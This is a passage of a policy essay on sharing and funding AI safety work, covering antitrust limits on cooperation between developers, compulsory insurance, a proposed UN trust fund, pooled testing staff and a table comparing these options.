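When the founders of the Frontier Model Forum announced it in 2023, they said that members must build frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety. These rules keep out companies that might misuse what they learn, but they also keep out careless developers, who most need the Forum's safety warnings if the aim is to reduce danger. The Forum could send non-members warnings about their own products without admitting them.

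American antitrust law sets another limit. It forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who win a case can collect three times their losses. The legal risk depends on what the companies discuss.

| What competing developers might agree | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| To warn one another about a weakness | Low |
| To use the same safety test | Low, if anyone may use it |
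| To require the same safeguards before a release | Higher |
| To delay their next models | High |

Safety is a weak defence under American antitrust law for an agreement that restricts competition. In the 1970s an American engineers' society forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that a private group could not override that decision because it thought competition was unsafe. AI developers that agreed to slow down for safety would have to explain why their case was different.

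Competitors have also been accused of using cooperation to hold safety back. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association over an agreement to share patents on pollution controls. The department alleged that they had used the agreement to avoid competing to develop the devices and to delay installing them. If no company installed them first, regulators could not cite one as proof that it was possible. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers that shared safety methods privately could be tempted to delay safety measures in the same way.

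On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Under US law, the subscribers will need evidence of an actual agreement, since companies may independently reach the same view. The case concerns the last row of the table, not warnings about weaknesses. It could still make lawyers more cautious about every row, because even a company that wins has to pay for its defence and may have to hand over internal messages.

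The companies disagree about the remedy. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published experts' views on the issue in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

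Both have precedents in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. The following year Congress exempted such sharing by statute for a limited period.

Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to correct than an exemption written into law, but it mainly describes what the regulators themselves will do, so subscribers could still sue. A legal exemption would prevent those lawsuits, which is a serious argument for having one. It should be narrow, though, because customers would lose their own means of stopping an agreement like the one the carmakers were accused of making.

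A sensible exemption might cover warnings, incident reports and shared tests. It could exclude prices and release dates, and require companies to give regulators a record of what they exchanged. This would probably protect most of the exchanges that make AI safer. It would not settle whether developers may agree to slow down, but a government that wanted a slowdown could order one rather than let the companies set the terms.

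### Insurance that pays for research

Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to pay for safety research. A law would require frontier developers to buy cover for the harm their models cause to others, so insurers would save money whenever accidents became rarer. To reduce accidents, they could charge careful developers less, insist on certain safeguards, and fund research.

American car insurers already do something similar. They fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings that drivers can read for free, whoever insures them.

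Competing insurers can free-ride just as developers do. If five insurers each covered one developer, each might gain too little from a research project to pay for it alone. A single insurer covering all five would get the whole saving in claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers an insurer that the developers own jointly, which would have this advantage. Such an insurer might share its findings only with its members, so any law creating it should also specify what it must publish.

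The more serious objection is that insurance gives good incentives to prevent harm up to the policy limit but weak ones beyond it. Suppose a disaster would cost society $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, but the policy pays out at most $1 billion. Research that halved the chance would be worth $500 million a year to society but only $5 million to the insurer. A government could add its own charge for the uncovered risk and spend the money on research, though it would have to estimate a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

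Compulsory insurance against catastrophic AI risks remains a proposal. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. If nobody will sell the insurance, a legal requirement to buy it is of little use and might in effect ban all companies except those rich enough to insure themselves. Fines would also raise the cost of accidents, as in Tsoy's model, without needing a willing insurer.

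### The United Nations and a trust fund

Poorer countries can do little with these national policies without financial help. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought together governments, companies, academics and civil society in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-leads called for a trust fund to help with costs and skills, and a common safety baseline to give all countries a minimum to aim for.

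India's minister of state for external affairs, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told the meeting that developing countries must close their capacity gaps before they can participate meaningfully in AI governance, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). If he is right, the fund has to come before the baseline, or at least at the same time. Otherwise, a rule requiring every public hospital to test its AI systems would force some countries to either break the rule or go without AI.

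A UN trust fund usually holds voluntary contributions for a stated purpose. At the New Delhi summit, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global AI fund of $3 billion. If a testing team costs $1 million a year, that would pay for one in each of 100 countries for 30 years. But Guterres wanted the fund to cover skills, data and affordable computing power, among other things, so safety would get only part of it.

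Voluntary funding invites free riding, as it did in the smallpox campaign. The Montreal Protocol's fund was more dependable because members had agreed on the share each would contribute. The Geneva dialogue cannot impose such shares because it is a forum for discussion. A few frontier developers could start the fund themselves, which would fit the argument that those who create a risk should pay to protect others from it.

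The shortage of specialists would also limit what funding could achieve. If 100 countries tried to hire experienced evaluators next year, they would mostly drive up pay for the same few hundred people, and the richest employers would keep them. A fund would do more good by spending its first years training new evaluators, though it would have fewer finished tests to show donors.

Countries also need to know whether commitments to responsible AI produce real improvements. At the dialogue, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, announced a "Global AI Progress Hub" and a report to track this. It describes the two as a global standard, but participation is voluntary. They would be most useful if they counted results, such as how many systems a country had tested before use, rather than signatures and published frameworks, which are easy to produce.

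### When a free tool goes unused

Publishing a tool removes one obstacle and leaves the others in place. The number of AI systems that a ministry can test is roughly

*N* = min(*T*, *S*, *C*)

where *T* is the number its tools could handle, *S* the number its staff have time for, and *C* the number it can pay to run. Suppose a ministry has software that could test 100 systems, computing power for ten, and one part-time employee who can manage two. It can test two systems. Better software would change nothing, and neither would more computing power. A second employee would double the total.

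Each organisation's testing is a small weakest-link good, limited by whichever resource is scarcest, and that resource differs from place to place. A university in Toronto may have skilled students but too little computing power, while a ministry in Malawi is probably limited by its staff. The testing software Inspect is free, but its users need to know some Python programming. They also need questions about local diseases in the local language, and clinicians to judge the answers.

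The UK AI Security Institute found that software was not enough, even for skilled users. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* explains that Inspect provides the tools, while the new guide records the methods and practices the institute's staff have developed while evaluating frontier systems. Written advice helps engineers who are new to safety testing, but it can't help an organisation that has no engineer.

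Countries could share testing staff as well as software. Suppose ten neighbouring countries each buy one important AI system a year, and testing one takes a team about a month. None could justify a permanent team alone, but together they could keep one busy for ten months of the year. Each country would lend doctors or teachers who know the local language, and the team would publish its findings so that other countries could use them. Governments could arrange this through the secretariat and steering group that the Trusted AI Commons already has.

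Computing power can be pooled too. California's 2025 law includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research on safe and equitable AI, though the plan depends on the state funding it. A similar cluster shared by several poorer countries would help once they had people to use it.

### The options compared

These policies work best together. A disclosure law can get a method published, a public grant can pay for turning it into a tool, and an international fund can pay for someone to use it. The table shows the status of these policies as of early December 2026.

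| Policy | Obstacle it removes | Who pays | Status | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted AI Commons | Cost of finding and buying tools | India for the secretariat; volunteers for the contents | Framework endorsed by 22 countries and UNICEF; related OECD catalogue growing | Tools need upkeep and skilled users |
| Public data trust | Secrecy and cost of safety data | Developers, through royalties, or taxpayers | Proposal | Developers may not need the trust's data |
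| Free tools and research grants | Cost | Taxpayers, companies and foundations | Running | Little direct help to those without staff |
| Public testing | Cost and skills | Taxpayers | Running, mainly for frontier models | Testers' time is scarce |
| Disclosure laws | Secrecy, in part | Developers | In force in the EU and California | Too little detail to copy a method |
| Patent pledges | Legal risk | Patent owners | None known specifically for safety | Secrecy matters more than patents |
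| Frontier Model Forum | Secrecy among members | Members | Agreement in place since 2025 | Excludes those who may need it most |
| Antitrust guidance or exemption | Legal risk | Almost no direct cost | Under debate; lawsuit filed in September | Could shelter harmful agreements |
| Compulsory insurance | Cost of research | Developers, through premiums | Proposal | Covers too little of a catastrophe |
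| UN trust fund | Cost and skills | Voluntary donors | Called for in July | Donors can free-ride |
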